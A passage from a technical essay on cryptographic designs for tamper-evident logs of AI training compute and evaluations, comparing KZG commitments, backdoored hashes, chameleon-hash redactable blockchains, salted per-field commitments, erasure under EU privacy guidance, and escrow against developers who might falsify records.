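A KZG commitment, named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg, treats the entries as values of a polynomial f, so that f(3) is the third entry. The public parameters hide powers of a secret number τ in exponents, which lets the operator compute the commitment g^f(τ) without knowing τ. To prove that the third entry is v, the operator supplies g raised to the power (f(τ) − v)/(τ − 3). Without τ, it can compute this only if X − 3 divides the polynomial f(X) − v evenly, which happens only if f(3) is v. An operator that knows τ can compute the fraction for any v, and so can prove that the third entry is 9 × 10^25 or any other value.

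A KZG proof on a commonly used elliptic curve takes 48 bytes, however long the log is. But Merkle proofs are already so short that the saving would matter little for a developer's log.

Even a function that looks like an ordinary hash may have a trapdoor. In *Malicious Hashing*, Albertini, Aumasson and colleagues (2014) changed an average of 40 bits in SHA-1's constants and produced pairs of valid programs, archives and images with the same hash. Companies use altered versions of standard functions in closed systems such as pay television. A verifier should therefore be suspicious of a log format that has its own "customised" SHA-256.

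*Highly-Effective Backdoors for Hash Functions and Beyond* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2024) describes a hash function whose designer can take an existing hash and find a new input with that hash and with chosen text in chosen places. The main example is a forged website certificate. A developer could use the same method to create a record with the same hash as the third entry but with 9 × 10^25 in the right field, as long as the format leaves room elsewhere for the data that the backdoor needs. Unlike a chameleon hash, the function takes no random number, so it could directly replace SHA-256 in a chain or a tree. The collisions don't reveal the backdoor to outsiders, who still can't make new ones.

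Experts can usually tell from such a function's design that a backdoor is possible, but people may use it anyway. Bellare and colleagues cite Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and NIST published as a standard. Its parameters included two points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew the discrete logarithm of one with respect to the other could predict the output. Researchers pointed this out, but the generator remained in wide use. A rival state therefore has good reason to be wary if a developer's government offers to choose the parameters for an AI log.

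### Parameters with no known trapdoor

For discrete-logarithm schemes, designers can remedy this by deriving h from public text. They hash an agreed sentence, turn the result into a number, and raise that number to the power (p − 1)/q so that it becomes a power of g. In the small example, (p − 1)/q is 2. If the hash of the sentence gives 8, then h = 8^2 = 64 = 18 mod 23, which is the same public key as before, but nobody chose x to get it. Anyone could still find x = 3 by trying all 11 possibilities, but such a search is infeasible with numbers of realistic size.

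Checking h alone isn't enough, because a developer who can choose g after seeing h can pick x = 3 and set g = h^(1/3). Dividing by 3 modulo 11 means multiplying by 4, so g = 18^4 = 4 mod 23, and the developer again knows that h = g^3. Both numbers must therefore come from a procedure that leaves the developer no choice. Lewis and colleagues recommend that every verifier regenerate the parameters when checking the proofs, and that the primes p and q also come from a verifiable procedure. Swiss Post and Scytl reported that they had fixed the flaw with a method from a US federal standard, FIPS 186-4. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so a sceptic doesn't need to trust the standard's publisher on this point.

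SHA-256 follows the same principle. Its 64 round constants come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, so its designers had little room to hide anything in them. A Merkle tree built on SHA-256 needs no further parameters.

The other constructions are harder to repair. Nobody has a simple way to turn public text into an RSA modulus that is hard to factor and has unknown factors, so designers must have several parties generate one jointly or use a different mathematical structure. For KZG commitments, many people can each contribute a random share to τ in a public ceremony, and τ stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys their share. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 drew more than 140,000 contributions. A ceremony among the developer's own employees would give outsiders no assurance, but a rival state that took part and destroyed its own share would not have to trust anyone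 else. States that joined the agreement later would have to trust that at least one original participant had destroyed its share.

If nobody knows the trapdoor x, g^m h^r is an ordinary Pedersen commitment. It binds everyone, including the operator, who can no longer edit a record without changing its hash. A scheme can't allow edits that preserve the hash and still be binding, because each such edit is a collision. Splitting the trapdoor among several parties changes only who must cooperate to produce one.

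Even if nobody knows the trapdoor now, a Pedersen commitment is a poor choice for records that must last decades. A large quantum computer could calculate x from h, and anyone who had x could then open every old commitment to different contents. Li and Liu note that almost all fully collision-resistant chameleon hashes have the same weakness, and their own alternative uses lattices. Signing the latest tree head again with a new scheme would not help, because the old commitments beneath it could still be opened to different contents. Before anyone could calculate x, the developer would have to commit to every old record again with SHA-256 and prove that the old and new commitments were to the same records. A log that uses salted SHA-256 commitments from the beginning avoids this problem.

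## Redactable blockchains: can an editable ledger still be append-only?

Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017), in *Redactable Blockchain*, proposed building blockchains with a chameleon hash, so that whoever has the secret trapdoor key can change an old block without invalidating the later ones. They gave four reasons for allowing edits. Bitcoin's blockchain contains images of child abuse and other illegal material, which everyone who keeps a full copy must store. European law gives people a right to have some personal data erased. Programs stored on a blockchain sometimes need corrections, and adding a whole new version each time wastes space. Banks that consolidate their accounts want to merge old transactions. An AI developer could make a similar case for removing an engineer's name from a training record, or dangerous text from a test transcript.

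### Where the chameleon hash goes

Each Bitcoin block contains a link s to the previous block, some content x, and a number ctr. Miners, the computers that compete to add blocks, keep changing ctr until the block's hash falls below a target. The next block's link is

s_next = H(ctr || G(s || x)),

where G and H are both based on SHA-256. Ateniese and colleagues keep the outer hash H and replace G with a chameleon hash, which also takes a random number r:

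s_next = H(ctr || CH(s || x, r)).

To edit the block, the trapdoor's holder replaces x and r with new values that give the same chameleon hash, and leaves s and ctr unchanged. The next block's link still matches, and the edited block's proof of work is still valid. All users must then adopt the edited chain in place of any other, even a longer one. The holder can also delete a block by giving the following block the deleted block's link and finding a new r for the following block. If a developer built its hash chain this way, it could delete the third of seven entries without changing h_7. A verifier who had saved the number of entries would notice that only six were left, but the developer could also use the trapdoor to insert a harmless entry and restore the count.

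Ateniese and colleagues built a prototype on version 0.12 of Bitcoin's main software and ran it on a private test network. With up to 2,000 transactions in a block, creating a block took hardly any longer than in ordinary Bitcoin, and editing or removing one took around ten milliseconds. They switched off the miners' puzzle, measured only work done in memory, and wrote the trapdoor into the source code. The experiment shows that edits take little computing time, but it doesn't show that anyone can keep the trapdoor safe.

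The designers expect edits to be rare and open to inspection. Existing miners have to accept the edited chain and can compare it with their old copies. But "new miners are oblivious", because the current chain contains no information about its past. A state that joined an AI agreement in its third year would likewise have no earlier copy of the log to compare.

### Two records under one root

The argument that such a ledger cannot be append-only rests on three premises.

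1. A saved root binds a party to a record only if that party cannot produce a different record that verifies under the same root.
2. After an edit that leaves the root unchanged, the old and new records both verify under it.
3. Whoever makes the edit has both records, because finding the new random number requires the old one.

The root therefore doesn't bind anyone who can edit, even if the list of roots only grows. This holds however the editor finds the second record, so it also applies to replacements for the chameleon hash. Calandra and colleagues describe editing methods based on polynomials and on RSA, and note that either may lose the history of changes.

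A designer can keep the editing power away from the log operator, so that the root still binds the operator, though not the editors. Alternatively, the designer can reject premise 2 by making verifiers check more than the root, such as signatures on each edit or a hash of the original content. The argument doesn't apply to erasure, because removing a record does not produce a second one.

### Giving the trapdoor to a regulator

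If a regulator generates the keys and keeps the trapdoor, the developer can't open the third commitment as 9 × 10^25 operations without the regulator's help. If the developer generated the keys, it could keep a copy of the trapdoor. If the regulator and developer colluded, a verifier with only an old root would detect nothing, so a rival state would have to trust the regulator completely.

Once the regulator has inspected the third entry and learned the random number, it can also produce a matching record with any figure it likes. If it accused the developer of exceeding the threshold, the developer could therefore claim that the regulator had forged the record. Sharing a secret key for message authentication codes causes the same problem.

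### Splitting the trapdoor

Ateniese and colleagues also suggest splitting the trapdoor among several parties. For a public blockchain, these could be the largest groups of miners, seven of which controlled almost 70% of Bitcoin's computing power at the time. In the simplest version, each party picks a random share, and the trapdoor is the sum of the shares.

In the small example from the discussion of chameleon hashes, p = 23, g = 4 and the trapdoor is 3 modulo 11. The regulator, a rival state and the developer might pick the shares 6, 9 and 10, which add up to 25, or 3 modulo 11. Each publishes 4 raised to the power of its share, modulo 23, which gives 2, 13 and 6. Their product modulo 23 is the public key, 18. Nobody has seen the trapdoor, and any two parties know nothing about it without the third share.

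This version assumes everyone follows the rules. A developer that publishes last can wait until it has seen 2 and 13, choose 3 as the trapdoor, and compute the public key 4^3 = 18 mod 23. It then divides 18 by 2 × 13, modulo 23, and publishes the result, 6. The others see the same number an honest developer would have sent, but this developer knows the whole trapdoor and can edit alone. All parties can prevent this by publishing commitments to their numbers before anyone reveals one. Ateniese and colleagues outline a stronger protocol that tolerates dishonest participants as long as at least two thirds of all participants are honest. They warn that these joint calculations may become too slow with more than about 200 parties.

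Other schemes require any k of n parties to cooperate on an edit, so k colluding parties can change every record but a smaller group can't change any. Splitting the trapdoor makes a secret edit harder to arrange, but in either version a verifier with an old root still can't detect it.

### Rules attached to each entry

*Fine-Grained and Controlled Rewriting in Blockchains* (Derler, Samelin and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme in which the writer of an entry decides who may edit it. The writer attaches a rule, such as "the regulator and the auditor together, or a court", then creates a one-off secret for the entry and encrypts that secret so that only people whose keys satisfy the rule can recover it.

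A developer writes its own entries, so it could include itself in the rule for who may edit them. Luo considers the danger that an owner sets a rule only the owner satisfies. Derler and colleagues also let any participant issue the keys, so the developer could issue them itself. They want an entry's history to stay hidden even if users' keys leak.

Later designs address other weaknesses. *Redactable Blockchain in Decentralized Setting* replaces a single, fully trusted key-issuing authority with several. In *Redactable Blockchain Supporting Rewriting Authorization Without Trapdoor Exposure*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) object that earlier schemes give editors the trapdoor itself, which they could pass on. Their scheme splits the trapdoor among a group of authorities, so an editor never receives it. A rival state would still have to trust that not too many of those authorities would cooperate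 with the developer.

*Building Traceable Redactable Blockchain with Time-Verifiable Chameleon Hash* (2025) includes a time period in each hash so that users can check when an edit took place. The scheme also lets anyone edit an entry after a set delay. This would be a serious flaw for training records that must last decades, because after the delay the root would no longer prove what the original entries said.

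### A second secret for each entry

In the scheme by Camenisch and colleagues, an edit requires a one-off secret as well as the long-term trapdoor. A developer that has both can still edit alone, but if the regulator has the trapdoor and the developer has the one-off secrets, each needs the other to make an edit. The developer can then no longer accuse the regulator of forging a record alone. But the two can still edit together, and a verifier with an old root would not notice. This arrangement would settle disputes between a company and its own government better than disputes between governments.

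### Signed edits

Tian, Liu and colleagues try to deter abuse by making edits traceable (*Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting*, 2021). A committee splits a master key among its members and grants editing rights. Each editor signs the changed record, so anyone can link the change to that editor's public key. If someone sells a device that combines several editors' rights, anyone can send it test messages to find out which rights it contains. The committee's members can change between periods, and they renew their key shares each time, so a thief has to steal enough shares within a single period to rebuild the master key.

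In *Time Updatable Policy-Based Chameleon Hash for Traceable and Accountable Redactable Blockchain*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that every redactable blockchain needs this kind of accountability. Their scheme provides proofs of redaction that anyone can check, as well as traceable identities.

Such measures can expose a rogue employee who edits a record through the official process. They are much less effective if the developer both writes the log and can edit it. The developer can compute a collision for a false record, sign that record as if it were the original, and leave out the signature that would mark it as an edit. A verifier who never saw the true record has nothing to compare the false one with.

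In Luo's scheme, where the trapdoors are public, users accept an edit only if an authorised editor and a group of witnesses have signed it. The system selects the witnesses by computing power or wealth, and they lose a deposit if they approve an abusive edit. Luo assumes a fully trusted central authority and an honest majority of users.

The hash does not cover these signatures. This matters less in a blockchain, because other computers have the original entry and would reject an unsigned change. But a false record without edit signatures looks like an unedited entry to a verifier that has only an old root.

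### Voting while keeping the old hash

Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan (2019), in *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting*, criticise the 2017 design because removing a block leaves no trace, and because sharing a trapdoor among thousands of Bitcoin users is impractical. They propose a design with no trapdoor at all. Each block has an extra field y, which stores the ordinary hash of its original link and content, G(s || x). The next block's link is

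s_next = H(ctr || G(s || x) || y).

In an unedited block, G(s || x) equals y. If someone replaces x with x*, G(s || x*) no longer equals y and the link fails. The verifier then recomputes the link with y in place of G(s || x*). If the link now holds, the block was edited, and the verifier checks whether miners approved the change.

Miners vote for an edit by including a hash of the proposal in the blocks they add. For Bitcoin, Deuber and colleagues suggest requiring votes in more than half of 1,024 consecutive blocks, a span of about a week. Edits could only remove data, and only data that no later payment depends on. In a test with 50,000 blocks and 5,000 edits, checking the chain took less than 3% longer than checking one without edits.

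Suppose a developer used this design and changed the third entry from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25. The stored y would still be the hash of the original record, and a verifier's saved head would depend on that y. The developer couldn't pass off the new record as the original without finding a collision in an ordinary hash function. An inspector who kept the original could prove that it was once in the log. Deuber and colleagues' design offers people the same protection if miners wrongly remove their data.

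The voters can authorise an edit, but verifiers will still see that the new content doesn't match the original hash. A developer's own log has no miners, so the developer would approve its own edits unless the rules gave the votes to outside witnesses. Verifiers could still detect those edits by checking the original hash.

Deuber and colleagues acknowledge that their blockchain does not meet the usual standard for an append-only ledger, called common prefix. This standard requires all but the last few blocks of an honest user's chain to appear unchanged at the start of every honest user's later chain. An approved edit breaks this rule because it changes the content of an old block. They therefore define "editable common prefix", which allows such a change only if the voters approved it. The original hashes still form an append-only sequence, but the readable content does not.

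### Logging every edit

Another option is to keep the original and record corrections separately. *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* (2024) describes a design by Marsalek and Zefferer that stores original data on one chain and corrections, which users approve by voting, on another. The design passes the growth test, as does a Merkle log when its operator adds an eighth entry to correct the third. Derler and colleagues reject this approach for personal data because the old content stays readable, which may break privacy law.

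Removing that content does not require a chameleon hash either. Manevich, Barger and Assa (2021), in *Redacting Transactions from Execute-Order-Validate Blockchains*, modified Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain system for organisations that know each other's identities. In their version, each block's hash covers only hashes of the users' data, and the data are stored in a separate part of the block. An organisation can delete the data without changing the chain, which newcomers can still verify.

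A developer might instead keep its chameleon hashes and promise to log every edit in an ordinary Merkle tree. After changing the third record, it would add an eighth entry with the date, the reason and the approver's name. Verifiers would notice if the developer later removed that entry, but nothing would force the developer to add it. A verifier can detect an unlogged edit only if the tree already contains an ordinary hash of the original third record, and that hash makes the chameleon hash unnecessary.

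The same reasoning applies to a later prototype that Ateniese and colleagues developed with the consulting firm Accenture, which leaves a permanent "scar" on edited blocks. The scar is reliable evidence only if the trapdoor's holder cannot edit a block without leaving one.

| Design | Who can change the third record | What a verifier with only an old root can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has the trapdoor | the developer | nothing |
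| Regulator has the trapdoor | the regulator, once it has seen the record | nothing |
| Any k of n parties can edit | any k of them | nothing |
| Rule attached to each entry | anyone who satisfies the rule, possibly the developer | nothing |
| Regulator's trapdoor plus developer's one-off secret | the two together | nothing |
| Traceable edits | anyone with editing rights, or enough committee members to grant them | nothing, if the editor hides the edit |
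| Public trapdoor with signatures | the developer, if nobody kept the original | nothing, if the developer leaves out the edit signatures |
| Voting with the old hash kept | a majority of voters, openly | that the new content doesn't match the old hash |
| Merkle log with ordinary hashes of all records | nobody, though the developer can add a correction | any false version of the original |

Only the last two designs let a verifier detect a changed record using an old root, and both do so with an ordinary hash.

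### Editable fields and a quorum of rivals

Redactable ledgers are easier to defend if they use chameleon hashes only for information that verifiers don't need to rely on. Luo's scheme lets the owner of each transaction mark it in advance as editable or immutable. In an AI log, regulators would have to make that choice for each field, because a developer would have good reason to mark its operation counts as editable.

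The third entry could have two parts. A salted SHA-256 commitment would cover the operation count, the dates, the chips and the model's fingerprint. A chameleon hash would cover the name of the engineer who started the run. The Merkle tree leaf would contain both values, so an ordinary hash would still protect the count if someone later changed the name.

Seven rivals could each hold a share of the trapdoor, with any five able to approve an edit. A secret edit would then require five of them to collude, whereas three dishonest witnesses are enough to create a split view in a system with seven witnesses and a quorum of five. Legitimate edits could continue even if two of the seven rivals refused to cooperate.

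This arrangement has a privacy benefit. Ateniese and colleagues object to keeping an ordinary hash of deleted data because anyone who still has the original can use the hash to prove that it was once in the ledger. With a chameleon hash, the original and its replacement have the same hash, so someone who leaked the engineer's name after the edit couldn't use the log to prove that the name was genuine.

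The arrangement also creates risks that ordinary witnesses don't. Witnesses who sign two conflicting heads can be identified from their signatures, but a secret edit leaves no such evidence. A thief who obtains five shares of the trapdoor can change every editable field in the log, back to the first entry, whereas one who steals a witness's key ten years from now can't alter the heads that verifiers have already saved. Renewing the shares, as Tian and colleagues propose, helps only if enough members erase their old ones, and members who plan to collude later can keep theirs.

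It may also be hard to decide which fields are harmless to edit. For example, a developer could change the meaning of an operation count, without changing the number, by editing a comment to say that the count covered two separate runs. A regulator would have to limit editable fields to information that could never affect how anyone reads the fixed ones.

### Surviving copies and trusted editors

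Editing a ledger doesn't remove the copies that people have already made. Ateniese and colleagues accept this, but say the purpose is to comply with the law. An organisation can pass an audit by deleting its old copies, which it couldn't do if it had to keep an immutable chain. Deuber and colleagues say that anyone who deliberately keeps removed material becomes liable for it.

A surviving copy of a compute log may be the only evidence of what the developer first recorded. An inspector could use that copy as proof if the log used an ordinary hash, but if a chameleon hash covered the operation count, a false record would match the hash equally well. The developer could then deny its original record, using the same deniability that protects an engineer's privacy.

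Editable ledgers also bring back the need for a trusted third party, which many blockchain designers set out to avoid. In *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs*, Zieglmeier and Loyola Daiqui (2021) require a log of how an employer uses its employees' data to be tamper-proof without a trusted third party, because the employer might want to remove incriminating entries. They argue that a private blockchain, where users must trust whoever can write to it, has no advantage over any other distributed database.

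Ateniese and colleagues suggest judges, Interpol or the International Monetary Fund as possible editors. Even if rival states could agree on such a group, they would be safer asking it to approve deletions in an ordinary Merkle log. If the group became corrupt, it could let evidence be destroyed, but it couldn't help the developer replace 1.2 × 10^26 with 9 × 10^25 under a root that verifiers had already saved.

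## Erasing a record's content while keeping its commitment

Even an honest developer will sometimes have to remove content from its records. A test transcript may contain personal data that European law requires the developer to erase, or a working recipe for a toxin, which someone could steal as long as a copy is stored. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for erasure, because the developer can usually keep them confidential without deleting them. However, it may have promised to delete a customer's material when their contract ends.

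In all these cases the developer only needs to remove the content, so it doesn't need chameleon hashes, which allow content to be replaced. A log of salted commitments already permits removal, because the developer can destroy an opening and leave the commitment in place. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) works out the details for a register of a company's AI systems, including their evaluations. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, not a standard.

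### One commitment for each field

If a developer commits to a whole entry with one hash, it has to open all of the entry or none of it. Reilly's format has a separate commitment for each field:

c = H(name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value)

H is SHA-256 by default, and the zero bytes separate the parts. Including the field's name stops the developer from passing off the opening of one field as that of another. Each field gets a new salt of at least 128 random bits. The operator sorts the commitments by field name and makes them the leaves of a small Merkle tree, built like the one in Certificate Transparency. The log entry contains the field names, the commitments and the tree's root. The operator keeps the values and salts in its own files, except for values it chooses to publish.

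Racioppi's log of AI agents' actions similarly stores hash commitments in place of sensitive details, so a company can later disclose one detail without keeping all of them in the log.

Reilly's formula could let a dishonest operator claim a different value for a record without changing its hash. The draft sets a minimum length for the salt but no fixed length, and it stores records in CBOR, a compact binary format in which values can contain zero bytes. Suppose a field gives the number of unsafe answers in a large automated test, and the true number is 65,541. CBOR encodes this as the bytes 1A 00 01 00 05, and 5 as the single byte 05. The operator could later claim that the salt was four bytes longer, that the last 00 was the separator between salt and value, and that the value was 5. The hash would match because the input is the same string of bytes. Verifiers can prevent this by accepting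 only salts of one fixed length.

### Why every field needs its own salt

If the "result" field can only be "pass" or "fail" and is hashed without a salt, a competitor can recover the value by hashing both words and comparing the hashes with the logged one. With a secret 128-bit salt, the competitor would have to try up to 2^129 combinations of salt and word, or about 6.8 × 10^38.

Using one salt for a whole record would be almost as bad. An inspector who received the opening of "result" would also know the salt for the field with the tester's name, and could instantly try all 5,000 names on a staff list. The developer also should not calculate its salts from a single master key, because it could then recreate any salt it claimed to have destroyed.

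After erasure, only someone who still has the salt can guess a field with few possible values. If every copy of the salt is gone, an attacker faces the same 2^129 combinations as before. Reilly warns that such a field remains guessable after erasure, but says elsewhere in the draft that nobody can search the possibilities without the salt.

### Disclosing one field and erasing another

Suppose the fifth of the log's seven entries records an evaluation and has four fields.

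| Field | Value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| model | fingerprint of the weights | c_1 |
| report | hash of the full test report | c_2 |
| result | fail | c_3 |
| tester | an employee's name | c_4 |

The draft allows only job roles, not names, but somebody typed a name by mistake. Let F_1 to F_4 be the leaf hashes of the four commitments, F_12 and F_34 the nodes above them, and Q the root of this small tree. The log entry contains Q, and L_5 is the entry's leaf hash in the main log.

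When a regulator asks for the result, the developer sends the field's name, the value "fail", its salt, and the hashes F_4 and F_12. The regulator then checks them.

1. Compute c_3 = H("result" || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || "fail").
2. Compute F_3 = H(0x00 || c_3).
3. Compute F_34 = H(0x01 || F_3 || F_4).
4. Compute H(0x01 || F_12 || F_34) and compare it with the root Q in the fifth entry.
5. Check the fifth entry's inclusion proof against R_7, the root of the main log. The proof consists of L_6, L_7 and N_1234.

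This log entry lists all four commitments, so the regulator could also compare c_3 with the list directly. The small tree becomes useful if the log contains only Q.

Reilly also has the developer sign each disclosure together with the recipient's name, so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it. But a careful leaker could pass on only the value, the salt and the hashes, which anyone can check against the log without the signature.

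The employee now asks the developer to remove the name.

1. The developer destroys the name and its salt, including any backups.
2. It adds an eighth entry, an erasure record, that identifies the fifth entry and the field "tester" and gives the time and the reason. The erasure record must not say who asked.
3. It leaves c_4 in place.

c_4 has not changed, so F_4, F_34, Q, L_5 and R_7 have not changed either. A verifier who saved R_7 can check an ordinary consistency proof from R_7 to the new root, R_8. The regulator's proof of the result also still works, although it includes F_4, the hash of a commitment that nobody can now open. If the developer had deleted c_4 and F_4 too, it could no longer prove the result to anyone who had only Q.

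The developer can't later replace the erased name with a different one unless it finds a collision. But nobody can check that it destroyed the original, and the erasure record proves only that the developer said it had destroyed the opening. In Reilly's worked example, a verifier in 2034 confirms that the erased field cannot be opened, but a verifier can't know that. People who received the opening earlier also still have it, and Reilly relies on contracts to deal with their copies.

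### Committing to transcripts

Reilly's draft forbids operators from putting a model's prompts or answers in the register, even as commitments, because anyone with the salt could use a commitment to confirm a guess about the text. The rule is reasonable for an inventory of a company's AI systems, but an evaluation log needs those commitments to back up its scores.

The developer should commit to each transcript separately, or even to each message, so that erasing one person's name destroys as little evidence as possible. For the same reason, the report whose hash goes in the "report" field should contain the root of a Merkle tree over the transcripts' commitments instead of the transcripts' text. If the report contained the text of all 200 transcripts, nobody could recompute its hash after the developer erased one.

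### Encrypting the content

A developer could also put encrypted records in the log and erase a record's content by deleting its key. Everyone who copies the log helps to preserve the evidence, and the developer only has to look after the keys.

However, those encrypted copies remain after the key is gone, and someone may break the encryption decades later. A 32-byte commitment to a long transcript doesn't have this risk, because it is far too short to contain the text. Encryption alone also doesn't bind the operator to one version of the content. With the very widely used AES-GCM method, someone who chooses two keys can construct one encrypted file that decrypts without error to a different message under each key, so the log would also need a commitment to the content.

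*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses the term "crypto-erasure", which usually means deleting a key, for a different method. aiAuthZ is a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may carry out each action and records its decisions in a hash chain. When a record passes its retention period, the gateway deletes the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the row, and records the deletion in the chain. The chain remains valid because its hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted version.

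The gateway encrypts all sensitive data under one master key, so it can't erase just one record by deleting that key. A forgotten backup of an erased record would also still be readable. The gateway signs a plain SHA-256 hash of each message. If the chain contains the same hash, anyone with a copy of the chain could confirm a guess at a short message, such as "approve the payment", even if no backup exists.

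### Removing secrets before signing

NovaFabric records the runs of AI agents in signed packages and includes what its developer calls a redaction attestation. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) explains that the software scans each package for passwords and similar secrets, then masks, hashes or drops the ones it finds. It records where it found and removed each value in a hash chain, so an auditor can check that nobody has altered this record since.

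Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that the attestation doesn't show that the package is free of secrets, because the scanner only finds what its rules cover. In a test, the scanner removed all 14 types of planted credentials that its rules supported and left nine decoys alone.

NovaFabric assumes that whoever holds the signing key is honest. A developer with the key could remove a damaging answer from a transcript and list it as a removed password. Unless the package kept a commitment to the removed text, nobody could later show what that text was. The scanner helps keep secrets out of a log, but the developer would still need field commitments for content it has to erase later.

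### Redactable and sanitizable signatures

In 2001, Ron Steinfeld, Laurence Bull and Yuliang Zheng proposed a way to remove parts of a signed document without invalidating the signature. Cryptographers now call such schemes redactable signatures. In a simple version, the signer divides the document into parts, builds a Merkle tree over their salted hashes, and signs the root. Anyone who has the document can then replace a part and its salt with the part's hash, and the root stays the same.

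Redactable signatures use nearly the same mathematics as Reilly's format, but they let someone other than the signer remove content. Suppose an independent auditor signs a full evaluation report and gives it to the developer. The developer can black out its trade secrets and pass the rest to a rival state, which can still verify the auditor's signature. The developer can't change any words, but it can choose which parts to remove. If each word were a separate part, it could remove "not" from "the model did not refuse". The auditor should therefore decide how to divide the report into parts, and any removals should be visible. Some redactable signature schemes deliberately hide removals, which makes those schemes unsuitable for audits.

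A sanitizable signature lets a chosen person replace certain parts of a signed document without invalidating the signature, so an auditor should never make an operation count or a score editable. Giuseppe Ateniese, Daniel Chou, Breno de Medeiros and Gene Tsudik introduced the idea in 2005, and their design uses a chameleon hash for each editable part.

### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

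The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the current version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines only partly cover chains that a single organisation controls, which would include a developer's own log, but they suggest that the same precautions could be useful there.

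In its guidelines, the EDPB treats a salted hash of personal data as personal data. It says that once the operator has deleted the salt, the hash "should not be linkable" to the original, provided the hash function is unbroken and the salt was well chosen and never leaked. It doesn't say outright that the hash then stops being personal data. The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally inadequate for a public blockchain. It also treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that even the best encryption will eventually become inadequate on a chain kept indefinitely.

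The EDPB is more positive in its guidelines about "perfectly hiding" commitments, where even someone with unlimited computing power can't tell which value a commitment contains. It says that if the operator deletes the value and the salt, nobody can recover or recognise the original data, and the remaining commitment is useless.

A SHA-256 commitment with a 128-bit salt falls short of this standard. Someone with unlimited computing power could try all 2^129 combinations of salt and value for the "result" field and would almost certainly find only one that matched. A 64-byte salt nearly meets the standard. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 2^256 different salts would match each possible value, so the hash would reveal almost nothing about the real value. Requiring exactly 64 bytes would also prevent the trick with the longer salt.

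Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding, but no perfectly hiding commitment can bind an operator with unlimited computing power. The commitment is consistent with every possible value, so such an operator can find an opening for whichever value it prefers. Hashing with a long salt is the better compromise for an AI log, because quantum computers threaten it far less than they threaten Pedersen commitments.

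The guidelines are not entirely consistent about whether to use such hashes. If an organisation must put personal data on a blockchain, they recommend recording only a proof that the data exists, such as a commitment or a keyed hash. But a later paragraph advises against recording personal data in hashed form, because correcting or erasing it is difficult. During the public consultation, some respondents asked for particular cryptographic methods to count as fully compliant. The EDPB's consultation report (2026) lists these requests among the misinterpretations of its draft and does not grant them.

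Whether a hash is personal data may also depend on who has it. The EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation on the same day. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone and personal for the organisation that keeps the key. On that view, c_4 would be personal data for the developer as long as the developer had the salt, but it might never be personal data for a witness who saw only the log.

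Removing the name may not make the entry anonymous. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) explains the draft's three tests for anonymous data: it must not single out one person's record, allow anyone to link that record to another about the same person, or allow specific inferences. If only one employee tested that model on that day, the fifth entry might still point to them without the name. The developer might then have to erase the date as well.

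Zieglmeier and Loyola Daiqui used similar legal reasoning in 2021. Their log identifies people only by pseudonyms. Each pseudonym is the hash of a new public key and appears in only one entry. They argue that deleting the link between a person and a pseudonym satisfies the right to erasure, because the remaining entry is anonymous.

Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether deleting a record's content but keeping its salted commitment meets a legal duty to erase. The draft therefore recommends keeping fields likely to contain personal data out of the register and referring to an internal file instead. That works well for an employee's name but would be a mistake for a transcript, because the developer could change the internal file.

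### When a developer destroys evidence

Reilly's draft lets the operator decide which fields it has to erase, so a developer that wanted to hide the "fail" in its fifth entry could destroy the opening for that commitment, add an erasure record, and cite privacy law. All the roots, signatures and consistency proofs would still be valid. The log would show that the developer had erased a test result, and when, but nobody could read the result any more.

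The simplest remedy is to count missing evidence against the developer. In the earlier biology test, 90 correct answers out of 200 trigger extra safeguards. Suppose the developer can open only 190 transcripts, which contain 84 correct answers. The regulator would count the other ten as correct, making 94, and require the safeguards. Destroying a transcript could then never improve the outcome for the developer. The rule would also penalize an honest developer whose disk failed, which gives developers a good reason to keep backups. The regulator could make an exception if an independent party had examined the transcript and approved the erasure beforehand.

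A law could also stop developers from using the duty to erase personal data as an excuse for deleting evidence. The EDPB says that organisations must erase personal data once they no longer need it and any legal retention period has ended, and the EU right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation. Legislators could therefore require developers to keep the openings of operation counts, scores and transcripts for a fixed number of years, much as California already requires for unredacted risk assessments. Names and contact details should be in separate fields, so that the developer can erase them and keep the evidence intact.

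Penalties and retention laws may not suffice if the hidden result is damaging enough. A stronger protection is escrow, in which independent organisations hold a copy of each opening from the day the developer logs the entry. The developer could encrypt each opening under a separate key and split that key among five organisations, so that any three could recover it. At least one trusted party has to check that the encrypted copy matches the commitment, because otherwise the developer could deposit nonsense. That party could decrypt a random sample of the deposits, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof for each one.

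Escrow makes legitimate erasure slower. If a record's key is split among five organisations and any three shares can recover it, at least three organisations must destroy their shares to make the key unrecoverable. A rival state that held one share could keep it forever, but could not recover the key with that share alone.

Every additional copy of dangerous material is a risk, even if encrypted. An inspector could instead examine the transcript at the developer's site, check it against the commitment, and sign a statement of how the model answered. The developer would log that statement and then destroy the opening. Later verifiers would have to trust the inspector's account of the transcript, so a rival state would want its own inspector present.
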